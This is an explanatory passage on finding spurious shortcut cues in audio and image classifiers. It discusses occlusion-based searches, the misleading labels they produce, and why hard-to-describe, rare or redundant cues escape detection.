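The search silenced short segments of each recording to find the moments that most influenced the classifier. Six audio models described those moments, and a language model looked for recurring descriptions. The search kept a description only if at least three of the six models supported it. It identified three of the four learned shortcuts and correctly reported no clock for the dogs. For the birds it produced only "continuous sound", and someone would have to listen to the recordings to learn that the sound was wind.

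The search also produced misleading descriptions. For a classifier trained on applause without laughter, it returned "explosion", which was probably a misdescription of the applause, and "beep", which may have come from music cut into short pieces. It also returned "crowd noise", which may be a real cue that the researchers had not planned, because 21 of the 30 applause recordings had crowd-related labels. A developer who did not know how the dataset was made could not easily tell these cases apart.

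### Why an unknown cue can escape

The audio search missed a quarter of the learned cues. If three methods each missed a quarter of all cues independently, only 1.6% of cues would be missed by all three. But their misses are unlikely to be independent, because the methods share several limitations.

Most of these tests can find only cues that a person or a language model thinks to describe. People choose which features to alter in a test, and a language model proposes the candidates in *SpurLens* and *UNMASK*. Some cues are hard to describe. The slight alterations that let a network classify CIFAR-10 photographs have no name, and a line of code about the words in a text cannot easily describe its tone. Ravuru and Srivastava had this problem with a dataset about following precise instructions. None of the 95 proposed patterns passed their checks, and they could not tell whether the data contained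 no cues or only cues that their code could not express.

These tests also need examples to compare. *SpurLens* needs photographs both with and without the cue, and *UNMASK* needs enough examples of a pattern to test it. A cue that appears in three training images is too rare to test this way, and one that appears in every available image of a class is just as hard to test because there are no images of that class without it. Editing the images could supply the comparison, but only if someone already knew what to edit.

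Tests can also miss a cue when another cue can take its place. Suppose a network labels a picture "boat" if it detects either water or a harbour wall, and nearly every training picture of a boat contains both. Removing only the water or only the wall leaves the answer unchanged, so a method that changes one feature at a time would miss both cues, even though the network never uses the boat itself. Testing pairs of cues would reveal the problem, but 1,000 candidate cues form 499,500 pairs, and there are far more combinations of three or more.

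Testing a model on data from a new setting avoids some of these problems, because its score can fall even if nobody has identified the cue it relies on. But if the boats in the new setting are also surrounded by water and harbour walls, a model that relies on those surroundings to recognise boats will still pass.
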